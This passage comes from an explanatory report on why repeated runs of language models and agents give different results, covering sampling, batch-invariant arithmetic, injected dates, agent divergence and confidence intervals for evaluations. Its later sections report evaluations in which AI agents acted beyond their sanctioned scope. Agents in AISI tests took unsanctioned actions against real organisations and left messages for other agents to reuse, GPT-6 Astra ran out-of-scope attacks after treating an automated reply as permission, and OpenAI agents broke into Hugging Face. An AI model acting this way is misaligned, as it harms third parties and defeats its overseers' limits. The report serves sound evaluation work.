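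Most of these studies also repeated only one stage of fine-tuning, often with LoRA, on a single base model. A commercial developer applies several stages and uses much more data. Later stages might correct the chance differences left by earlier ones, or they might build on them, as when reinforcement learning rewards whatever a model already happens to do. To find out, someone would have to repeat the entire post-training of a large model many times and measure its conduct after each stage.

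## Why the same trained model can answer differently each time it is started

Every copy of a finished model has the same weights, but the model can still answer differently each time it is started. The program that generates the text may draw tokens at random, the chips may round numbers differently, or the context may have changed without the user noticing.

### Random draws and temperature

With only two candidate tokens, whose scores are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the formula that turns scores into probabilities becomes

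$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores divided by the temperature $T$. If the first token leads by 1, its probability is 73 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.3, the divided gap is 3.3 and the probability is 97 percent. If the two tokens are the possible answers to a question that someone asks ten times, the chance of getting the same answer at least nine times is 20 percent at temperature 1 and 96 percent at 0.3.

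Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran this kind of test on real models. They asked each question in MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU test, ten times at each of three temperatures, and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers agreed. These are the results for a model with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion:

| Temperature | Llama-3-8B-instruct: consistent questions | Average accuracy | Llama-3.3-70B: consistent questions | Average accuracy |
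|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79% | 64.5% | 98% | 80.5% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 63.4% | 96% | 80.5% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 61.6% | 94% | 80.5% |

At temperature 1, the smaller model was inconsistent on half the questions, yet its ten test scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. This made its next score easy to forecast, even though many of its individual answers were hard to predict. Consistent answers were not always correct. At temperature 0.3, the smaller model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer on 22 percent of all questions.

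The criterion is also more lenient than it sounds. Pinhanez and colleagues treat nine matching answers out of ten as equivalent to 99 percent reliability, but a model that gives its most common answer 90 percent of the time would pass 74 percent of the time. Some of the questions counted as consistent would therefore get different answers if a thousand customers asked them.

A model's decision to refuse a request can also change from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that these decisions flipped at an average rate of 19.4 percent at temperature 1. At temperature zero the rate was still 7.8 percent, which sampling can't explain. The paper also reports that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts. A user who wants a harmful answer can ask again, and if a prompt succeeds one time in ten, 20 attempts have an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

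### Why a busy server changes the answer

The standard routines for generating text add partial sums in a fixed order, whichever of the chip's cores finishes first. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines argued in September 2025 that the usual explanation for variation at temperature zero is therefore mostly wrong. That explanation is that cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of addition and so the rounded sum. He and his colleagues multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU), which works in parallel and rounds, and every result was identical to the last bit.

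The same model can answer differently because the number of requests the server handles together changes. Servers group requests into batches to use their chips efficiently, and the software chooses how to divide the work based on the size of the batch. Suppose each request needs a sum of 100 numbers. With 500 requests, there is enough work for each of the chip's cores to add up whole sums. With only a few requests, most cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into five groups of 20 and then add the five subtotals. Each method gives the same result every time it is used on the same numbers, but the two methods round at different points, so their results can differ slightly.

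If a server received exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would give the same answers again. But a user can't control how many other people are using the server, and the size of the batch can affect the answer, even though other users' text doesn't leak into it. Servers without GPUs have the same problem, as He and colleagues point out.

In one test, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other eight said "New York City".

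He and colleagues then replaced the routines that add up numbers with batch-invariant ones, which add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were now identical. The chip was still computing in parallel and rounding, so this is strong evidence for their explanation, though the test used one prompt and one model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and builds on these batch-invariant routines to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a program for serving language models.

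Determinism made the server slower. Generating about 100 tokens for each of 1,000 requests on a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention routine reduced that to 42 seconds, still 62 percent longer than with the ordinary software. The researchers had not put much effort into speed, so the slowdown can probably be reduced further.

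### Which tokens are most affected

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined the probabilities a model uses to choose each token. They ran test questions on four models with 8 to 12 billion weights, using four types of chip, and mixed each question with others in batches of 2 to 16. They ran each configuration 50 times. They compared the probabilities only up to the point where the first run diverged, because after that the runs no longer shared the same context.

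Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly varied, even though the raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere. This follows from the two-token formula, in which a small change in the score gap changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times that amount (at temperature 1). If rounding changes the gap by 0.06, a probability of 50 percent moves by 1.5 percentage points, and a probability of 99 percent moves by only 0.06 percentage points.

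The variation was about the same for all four models and all four chips. Tests on versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion weights showed no clear effect of size. Fu and colleagues conclude that when one model's answers vary more than another's, it is probably because that model writes longer answers or more often gives nearly equal probabilities to its top choices for the next word. If they are right, a developer could estimate a model's sensitivity to rounding from the probabilities in a single run.

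Rounding can also change an answer when the temperature is above zero and the seed is fixed. If the boundary between two tokens' shares of the probability moves by 1.5 percentage points, the same pseudo-random number selects a different token in about 1.5 percent of cases. The same seed may therefore produce a different answer when the server is busier.

### Chips and number formats

Batches are only one of the things that can change the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes, always at temperature zero. They repeated this with three number formats: bfloat16, FP16 (which also uses 16 bits but stores more digits) and FP32. The largest spread in accuracy came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. These are its standard deviations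 across the 12 settings:

| Number format | Accuracy, 30 competition problems | Length of the answers to them | Accuracy, 500 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 9.2 points | 9,190 tokens | 1.0 points |
| FP16 | 5.7 points | 5,990 tokens | 1.1 points |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 points |

The 9-point figure is equivalent to fewer than three answers on a test of 30 problems. On the 500 problems, over 90 percent of the texts diverged at some point with bfloat16, compared with 2.2 percent with FP32. The standard deviation of accuracy with bfloat16 was still only 1 point.

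Yuan and colleagues also argue that rounding makes results less reliable when researchers sample answers at random and average them, but the evidence for this is weaker. For the two reasoning models, averages over 16 attempts at the 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.7 points across settings in bfloat16, but random draws alone could cause a sampling error of up to 2.3 points in such an average. With 64 attempts, the average for one of the models varied more in FP32 than in bfloat16. Rounding may have done little more here than replace one set of random draws with another.

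The two studies found opposite patterns for batch size, but they tested different things. Fu and colleagues kept the batch size fixed while changing the other questions in the batch, and found that probabilities varied more when the batch was larger. Yuan and colleagues compared hardware settings and found more variation in smaller batches. Neither result establishes which batch size is safest in general.

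### How small chances add up over a long answer

Suppose two runs of a model have produced the same text so far, and there is a small chance $p$ that they choose different tokens at the next step. If this chance is the same at every step, the probability that the runs still match after $L$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^L$$

Here is how that works out for a chance of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, and for one ten times smaller:

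| Length of the answer | Still identical at $p$ = 0.0005 | Still identical at $p$ = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 61% | 95% |
| 2,000 tokens | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.7% | 61% |

A model that answers in a few sentences may therefore look deterministic, while one that reasons for 10,000 tokens almost never repeats itself exactly, even if rounding affects each token equally in both.

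Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two highest scores across 2.6 million tokens generated at temperature zero. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. In the two-token formula, a gap of 4 gives the higher-scoring token a probability of 98 percent. But about 1 percent of tokens had a gap below 0.1, and about 1 in 10,000 had one below 0.001. Moving from one type of GPU to another changed the gap by a median of 0.063 in bfloat16.

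A token flips only if the change exceeds the gap and goes in the right direction, which it does half the time. For small $x$, the share of tokens with a gap below $x$ was roughly $0.1x$, so a change of 0.063 flips a token with probability of about ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.003. At that rate, only about half of all pairs would still match after 200 tokens. This fits the results for three models on four tests, where 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and test, produced different texts on at least one pair of GPU types.

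In the same measurements, the share of near-ties is proportional to the size of the rounding error, so one more decimal digit makes flips ten times rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them. To eliminate them, the software has to add the numbers in the same order every time. Cooper and colleagues did this for the layers that do most of the arithmetic, and the texts then matched on all three GPU types for every problem except one, where the top two tokens were exactly tied on one of the GPUs.

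The compounding formula is only an approximation. Cooper and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured share of diverging problems in 18 cases, and the median prediction was 1.5 times too high. One likely reason is that near-ties are not spread evenly. If some answers contain many of them and others almost none, fewer answers diverge than if the same number of near-ties were spread evenly.

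The Feynman prompt shows how uneven this can be. All 1,000 completions matched for 102 tokens, then split where the top candidates for the next token were nearly tied. No completion appeared more than 78 times, so fewer than 8 percent of pairs can have matched after 1,000 tokens, whereas the formula predicts 61 percent at a flip chance of 0.0005. The formula works reasonably well for the average over many prompts but is a poor guide to any particular one. It also counts harmless changes of wording as divergences, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City", which are both correct.

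### Dates, instructions and other hidden differences

Even with perfectly repeatable arithmetic, a hidden change in the context, such as a different date, can change the answer. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) points out that many open models, including ones from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, come with a template that inserts the current date before the user's message. Of 16 published papers that used such models, 13 named the GPU, but none stated the date the model had been given.

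*Dating the Model* (2026) changed only this date in tests of nine models on six datasets. Accuracy changed by up to 6 percent on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 percent on mathematics problems, and the share of programming tasks solved at the first attempt changed by up to 7 percent. Some models also swapped places in the rankings. The date had a larger effect when the models were made to reason step by step.

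These are the largest effects, and the typical effect was much smaller. In one comparison, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78 percent of the average accuracy, or about half a point for a model that gets 60 percent right. Six wordings of the system prompt produced the same spread, so it seems unlikely that the models were drawing conclusions from the date itself. *Dating the Model* suggests that they may have been trained with one fixed system prompt throughout post-training, which would make them sensitive to any change in it.

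The date had a larger effect in these experiments than batch size or number format. The 9-point spread that Yuan and colleagues found is consistent with this, because it came from a very small test and a model that wrote very long answers. Which cause matters more probably depends on the model and the task.

A changed date is also easy to mistake for a hardware problem. When Cooper and colleagues ran a Llama model on different GPUs over two calendar days, up to 37.6 percent of prompts produced different text on different chips. When they repeated the comparison with the date fixed, they found no differences.

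Some behaviour changes less from one system prompt to another. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for how models misuse stored memories about their users, compared system prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found no systematic effect on failure rates. With all three prompts, GPT-5.2 scored 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.00. But the comparison used only 50 samples, so it could have missed a real difference of a few points, and a model that always fails can't get any worse. The result suggests that a strong tendency persists under a new system prompt, but small changes could still matter in borderline cases.

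Stored memories, available tools and database entries can also differ from one start to the next, and a timeout may make the program retry a step. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the complete context and replaying recorded tool results to repeat a run exactly.

### Whether to remove the variation

The case for deterministic operation is strongest in testing. A developer who changes a model and then gets a different answer wants to know whether the new version or a busier server caused the difference. Auditors in finance, medicine or law may need to reproduce the exact answer a customer received. Pinhanez and colleagues add that in many countries a company that gives customers different answers to identical questions may face claims of deception or discrimination.

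Thinking Machines gives another reason, from reinforcement learning. One program generates the model's attempts and another calculates the weight adjustments. If the two programs round differently, the developer is in effect training a slightly different model from the one that made the attempts. In one experiment, training that ignored this mismatch collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs agreed to the last bit, and also when a standard mathematical correction was used without determinism. So the mismatch is worth dealing with, but exact arithmetic isn't the only way to do it.

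Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic operation should not become the norm. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. In their example, a recipe calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, and the model gives "eggs" a probability of 50.0 percent and "butter" 49.9 percent. A tester who always sees "eggs" would never learn that "butter" was almost as likely. They warn that testers can miss rare dangerous answers in the same way, and that an attack that succeeds against a deterministic model will succeed every time.

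One study tested 17 models on four language tasks with reworded questions. It compared a single answer at temperature zero with a majority vote over ten answers at a temperature such as 0.7. With single answers, Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was 0.79 to 0.82 times its accuracy on the originals. With the vote, this ratio rose to between 0.85 and 0.91, and most other models also had a higher ratio.

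The experiment shows that one answer at temperature zero is a poor summary of a model, but it doesn't count against batch-invariant arithmetic, because temperature and repeatability are separate settings. With repeatable arithmetic, a tester can still use temperature 0.7, draw ten answers with ten different seeds and take a vote. Anyone who later uses the same seeds and context will get the same ten answers. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental differences in arithmetic, but their comparison changes only the sampling. They accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for checking that a new version still behaves like the old one.

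Testers can get repeatable results and still see the range of a model's answers. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1 percent of the time. Testing only at temperature zero will probably never reveal this, because the harmful answer is never the most likely one. Sampling a hundred answers at the temperature used in the product has a 63 percent chance of revealing it, and with repeatable arithmetic the developer can reproduce it and study it.

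If the product runs at temperature zero with batch-invariant arithmetic, the harmful answer to that exact prompt should never appear. But users will word the request in many ways, and some wordings may make the harmful answer the most likely one. Rerunning the original prompt would not reveal those wordings, so testers would have to vary the wording instead of the seed.

The main practical objection to deterministic generation is still that it is slower, but engineers have begun to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed, periodically checks it against a deterministic calculation and corrects any mismatch. Only requests that need a reproducible answer go through this check, so a provider could use it for audits and skip it for ordinary chats. *CoRun* (2026) reports that this works well when few requests need determinism. When all of them do, as in model testing,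 it reports that the constant checking makes *LLM-42* slower than both *CoRun*'s own method and batch-invariant arithmetic. *Detent* (2026) claims batch-invariant operation at close to normal speed.

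## How repeated runs of the same agent part ways

An agent's output can be a command, and two runs that issue different commands get different results. Each run then chooses its next action based on those results, so the runs can move further apart with every step. When a chatbot words the same answer differently, the change in wording usually has no further effect.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that varying tool results can make runs diverge even at temperature zero, so the first difference need not come from rounding or random draws.

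### One phrase and two outcomes

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B on a programming task at temperature zero. The agent had to extend the Paginator, a part of the web software Django that splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of the runs were identical. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

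The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. The first had the right file but inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

It is less certain that the change of phrase caused the failure. The agent made many more choices afterwards in both runs, and any of them could have gone differently. To find out, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates. If the rates were equal, the change of phrase was the first of many differences between the runs but did not affect the chance of success.

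### Sixty thousand attempts at programming tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the overall effect of such differences using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, zero and the recommended setting. Each of the 12 configurations attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts with about 31 tool calls each.

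These are the average scores, with the standard deviation between the ten runs:

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
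| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Most papers on agents report a single run, so a claimed improvement of 2 or 3 points may be due only to chance.

Temperature zero did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs, and in four of them the spread was larger. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this isn't good evidence that temperature zero makes agents less consistent. Temperature zero mostly delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56, which is still very early in a long run. It also cut that agent's score by 11 points, so a developer who tested at temperature zero and shipped at 1.0 would have underestimated the score.

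The choice of scaffold made far more difference than chance did. Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9 percent with the other. A forecast for a model is therefore of little use for predicting an agent's behavior unless it also specifies the scaffold.

Repeating the test makes small differences measurable. If single-run scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of runs each agent needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5 percent significance level is about

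$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With the median spread of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

### At least once, or every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. Two other measures do. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If an agent has solved a task $c$ times in $m$ attempts, the estimates for that task are

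$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

Pass^k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes, and pass@k is the share that contain at least one success. For a task solved in 7 of 10 attempts, there are 252 possible groups of five. In 21 of them all five attempts succeed, so pass^5 is about 8 percent. Only three attempts failed, so every group of five includes a success and pass@5 is 100 percent. The agent's score on each measure is the average over all tasks.

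DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had an average of 34.4 percent at its recommended temperature. The table compares its results with those of two imaginary agents that have the same average:

| Agent | Solved at least once in five attempts | Average | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 34.4% of tasks | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Has a 34.4% chance on every task | 88% | 34.4% | 0.5% |
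| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |

The real agent lies between the two. In five attempts at each task, it would solve 15.5 percent of the tasks every time, 47.1 percent never, and the other 37.4 percent some of the time. It succeeded in about half of its attempts at those mixed tasks, so knowing its exact average would not help predict the next outcome on them.

The right measure depends on the use. If a programmer can check the results and discard the failures, pass@k shows what retrying can achieve. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended needs pass^k. For harmful behaviour, the relevant measure is similar to pass@k, but it is the chance of at least one harmful run rather than at least one success. Suppose two agents each misbehave in 2 percent of all runs, but one has the same small chance in every situation while the other always misbehaves in one situation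 out of 50. Over five runs in a randomly chosen situation, the chance of at least one bad run is 9.6 percent for the first agent and 2 percent for the second. Retesting the same situation helps testers expose the first agent, but they have to try more situations to expose the second.

### Stable tools and unstable details

Two runs can differ in wording and still do the same thing. Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs at three levels: which tools the agent called and in what order, which arguments it gave them (such as a date or a search phrase), and what it finally told the user. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference had to start with the model.

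The similarity of two tool sequences was calculated by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, dividing that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run finds an email, looks up the sender and schedules a meeting, and another skips the lookup, the similarity is 1 minus 1/3, or 0.67. The similarity of the arguments in two matching steps was the share of all their name-and-value pairs that appeared in both steps.

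On average, tool sequences scored 0.87 and arguments 0.69. Fewer than 5 percent of final answers matched word for word. Agents' actions are thus more predictable than their wording, which suggests that their conduct varies less than the token-level differences described above would indicate.

The gap between tools and arguments is partly a result of the scoring. Arguments were compared step by step, so once a run skips a step, its later calls are compared with calls to different tools and score zero, even if it schedules the same meeting. Yagubyan also reports that 60 percent of first differences occurred in the first two steps and suggests monitoring only those. But these tasks took about two or three tool calls on average, which left few later steps where runs could first differ, so the advice may not hold for an agent that makes 31 calls.

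Runs with similar tool sequences were also more often correct. When the similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent when it was lower. The consistency of the tools' arguments was not significantly associated with correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in them benign. That is reasonable for the wording of a search or the format of a date, but a different recipient or amount of money could do serious damage even if the sequence of tools stayed the same.

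Vague requests made agents less consistent. Argument scores averaged 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the others, a larger difference than the choice of model made. A developer can therefore make an agent somewhat more predictable by giving it clearer instructions.

Another option is to train agents for consistency. Abichandani and colleagues define an agent's inconsistency from a given point as the expected disagreement between two independent runs that start there:

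$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a'_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the two runs' actions at step $t$. The disagreement $d$ is 0 if the actions mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, two runs score 1 if they contradict each other at the first step and agree afterwards, and 10 if they contradict each other at every step forever. Like the argument score, this measure pairs actions by step, so it also penalises runs that do the same things in a different order.

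The researchers trained a small network to estimate $U$ and used it as a reward in fine-tuning. The variation in agents' progress between runs, relative to the average, fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 50.5 percent, and final progress improved in all eight. Because this measure of variation divides by the average, some of the apparent gain in consistency may come from better performance.

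### Steady totals and changing outcomes

The models in these experiments are fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, but stronger agents show a similar pattern. In a benchmark introduced by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, an agent must work out the hidden rules of a simulated system. It buys experiments within a budget and submits a model of the system, which passes if it predicts experiments the agent has not seen. The researchers repeated the test three times with four agents:

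| Agent | Systems | Solved in each of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 18, 18, 16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 17, 16, 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 11, 13, 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 9, 8, 12 |

The number of systems each model solved, out of 80, hardly changed from round to round. But a later attempt had the same outcome as the first on only 88 percent of systems for DeepSeek and Gemini, and on 78 percent for GPT and Claude. At 88 percent, about ten of the 80 outcomes change. DeepSeek solved 18 systems in each of its first two rounds, so in the second it would have lost about five and gained about five others.

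The percentages are a poor guide to which agents are more predictable, because an agent that fails on most systems will often match its own earlier outcomes by chance. An agent that solved 18 of 80 systems at random would match them 65 percent of the time, and one that solved half would match them 50 percent of the time. Corrected for chance with the kappa formula used for the PolyPythias models, agreement is about 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.55 for the two stronger agents. Each round also added different random noise to the measurements, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

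### What ten runs can establish

Tests for dangerous abilities usually involve far fewer runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has an exercise called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the exercise would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

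The observed rate is 30 percent, but the model's true rate could be quite different. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Ji and colleagues also use. It contains every true rate $p$ that lies close enough to the observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent runs:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the typical error of an observed rate when the true rate is $p$, and 1.96 such errors cover about 95 percent of cases. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the condition holds from about 11 to 60 percent. These are the intervals for several results:

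| Successes | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22–40% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |

In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI had used a newer checkpoint with different weights, so this was not a repeat of the earlier test (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The two results could still have occurred without any improvement. If both checkpoints had the same chance of success and finished nine of the 20 runs between them, a gap of at least three would occur 37 percent of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished a second exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had finished that exercise before.

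Two reports give similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 of 10 runs for The Last Ones, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives 3 of 10 in AISI's May results. Ordinary variation between runs could explain a difference of one.

Results were much more uniform in a later, harder AISI exercise. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that a technical fault didn't cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. A set-up error had given the two Astra models more access at the start than AISI intended, so their completion rates may not hold for a corrected version.

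Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to make outcomes more variable, because early differences have more time to spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes very long runs, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and the median about 15 hours. Their times varied, but all of them succeeded. An agent that can recover from a bad start may reach the same result by different routes. Success or failure is hardest to predict when an agent succeeds about half the time, so a dangerous ability may be least predictable when a model is just acquiring it.

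### Ten of 122 runs

In July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks, AISI found conduct it had not been looking for. The agents had internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs by seven models, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

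Ten of 122 is 8.2 percent, with a Wilson interval of 4.5 to 14.4 percent. That looks much more precise than the interval for ten runs, but it treats all 122 runs as if they came from one agent in one situation. Separating the models gives a different picture:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
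| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The observed rate for Mythos 5 lies well outside the interval for the whole group. The pooled rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often and observed the same rate, the total would have been 19 of 165, or 12 percent. The pooled interval is therefore relevant only to someone using the same mixture of models and tasks.

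The rate of 9 in 43, or 21 percent, combines runs under different conditions. The runs used two networks, and in some of them a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could only solve the task by going beyond its intended scope. AISI says the mistake does not fully explain the conduct, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. But the rate with correct instructions could be quite different from 21 percent.

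Splitting the data leaves few runs in each group, and the intervals widen again. A hierarchical model offers a compromise: it estimates a separate rate for each model and task, but bases the estimate for a group with few runs partly on data from the other groups. AISI's *Blog* describes one such framework, HiBayES. The same page lists a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise enough.

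### When one run affects another

All of these intervals assume that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in another. The runs in AISI's test were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with material for them to reuse, which later agents found and used. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

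A standard approximation shows how much information dependence can cost. If $n$ runs fall into groups of $m$, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Take 100 runs in groups of ten, with unwanted behaviour in 10 of them. If the runs are independent, the interval is 5.5 to 17 percent. With a correlation of 0.2 within groups, they are worth only 36 independent runs, and the interval widens to about 4 to 24 percent. If every run simply copied the others in its group, 100 runs would be worth ten.

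There is no reliable value of $\rho$ for the nine Mythos 5 runs. If one agent's messages had prompted all the others, the nine runs would count as a single independent case, and the intervals in the table would be far too narrow. A shared memory store, website account or faulty set of instructions can have the same effect without any messages, because the agents may all go wrong together.

Dependence also changes the worst case. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 percent chance of misbehaving. If they are independent, there is a 37 percent chance that none misbehaves, and more than five misbehaving would be extremely unusual. If they all follow the first one, there is a 99 percent chance that none misbehaves and a 1 percent chance that all 100 do. The average number is one in both cases, so a developer who had estimated the rate perfectly could still be unprepared for all 100 misbehaving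 at once.

### The same models in different tests

AISI later built a new evaluation that ran entirely in simulation, again with the model's filters against cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

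Without the number of runs, the uncertainty in these percentages can't be calculated. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that would produce these two figures is 48, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The intervals would then be 18 to 43 percent and 2 to 17 percent, which suggests a real difference between the models in this test. More runs would narrow these intervals if the runs were independent.

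What the agents read during a run also affected their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. It still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope. According to AISI, the main limitation of the results is that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation, in which case they may behave differently elsewhere.

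OpenAI found the opposite order in a test it designed after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0 percent. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its new model as the better behaved one, but both results can be correct, because the two tests put the models in different situations and a low rate in one did not rule out a high rate in the other.

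## Forecasting a model's conduct before release

A developer may test a model thousands or hundreds of thousands of times before release, but users may then send it many millions of requests. The developer therefore has to use the tests to predict behaviour too rare to appear in them, and behaviour in situations the testers did not choose.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails at rate $p$ and the trials are independent. The chance that $n$ trials show no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably open:

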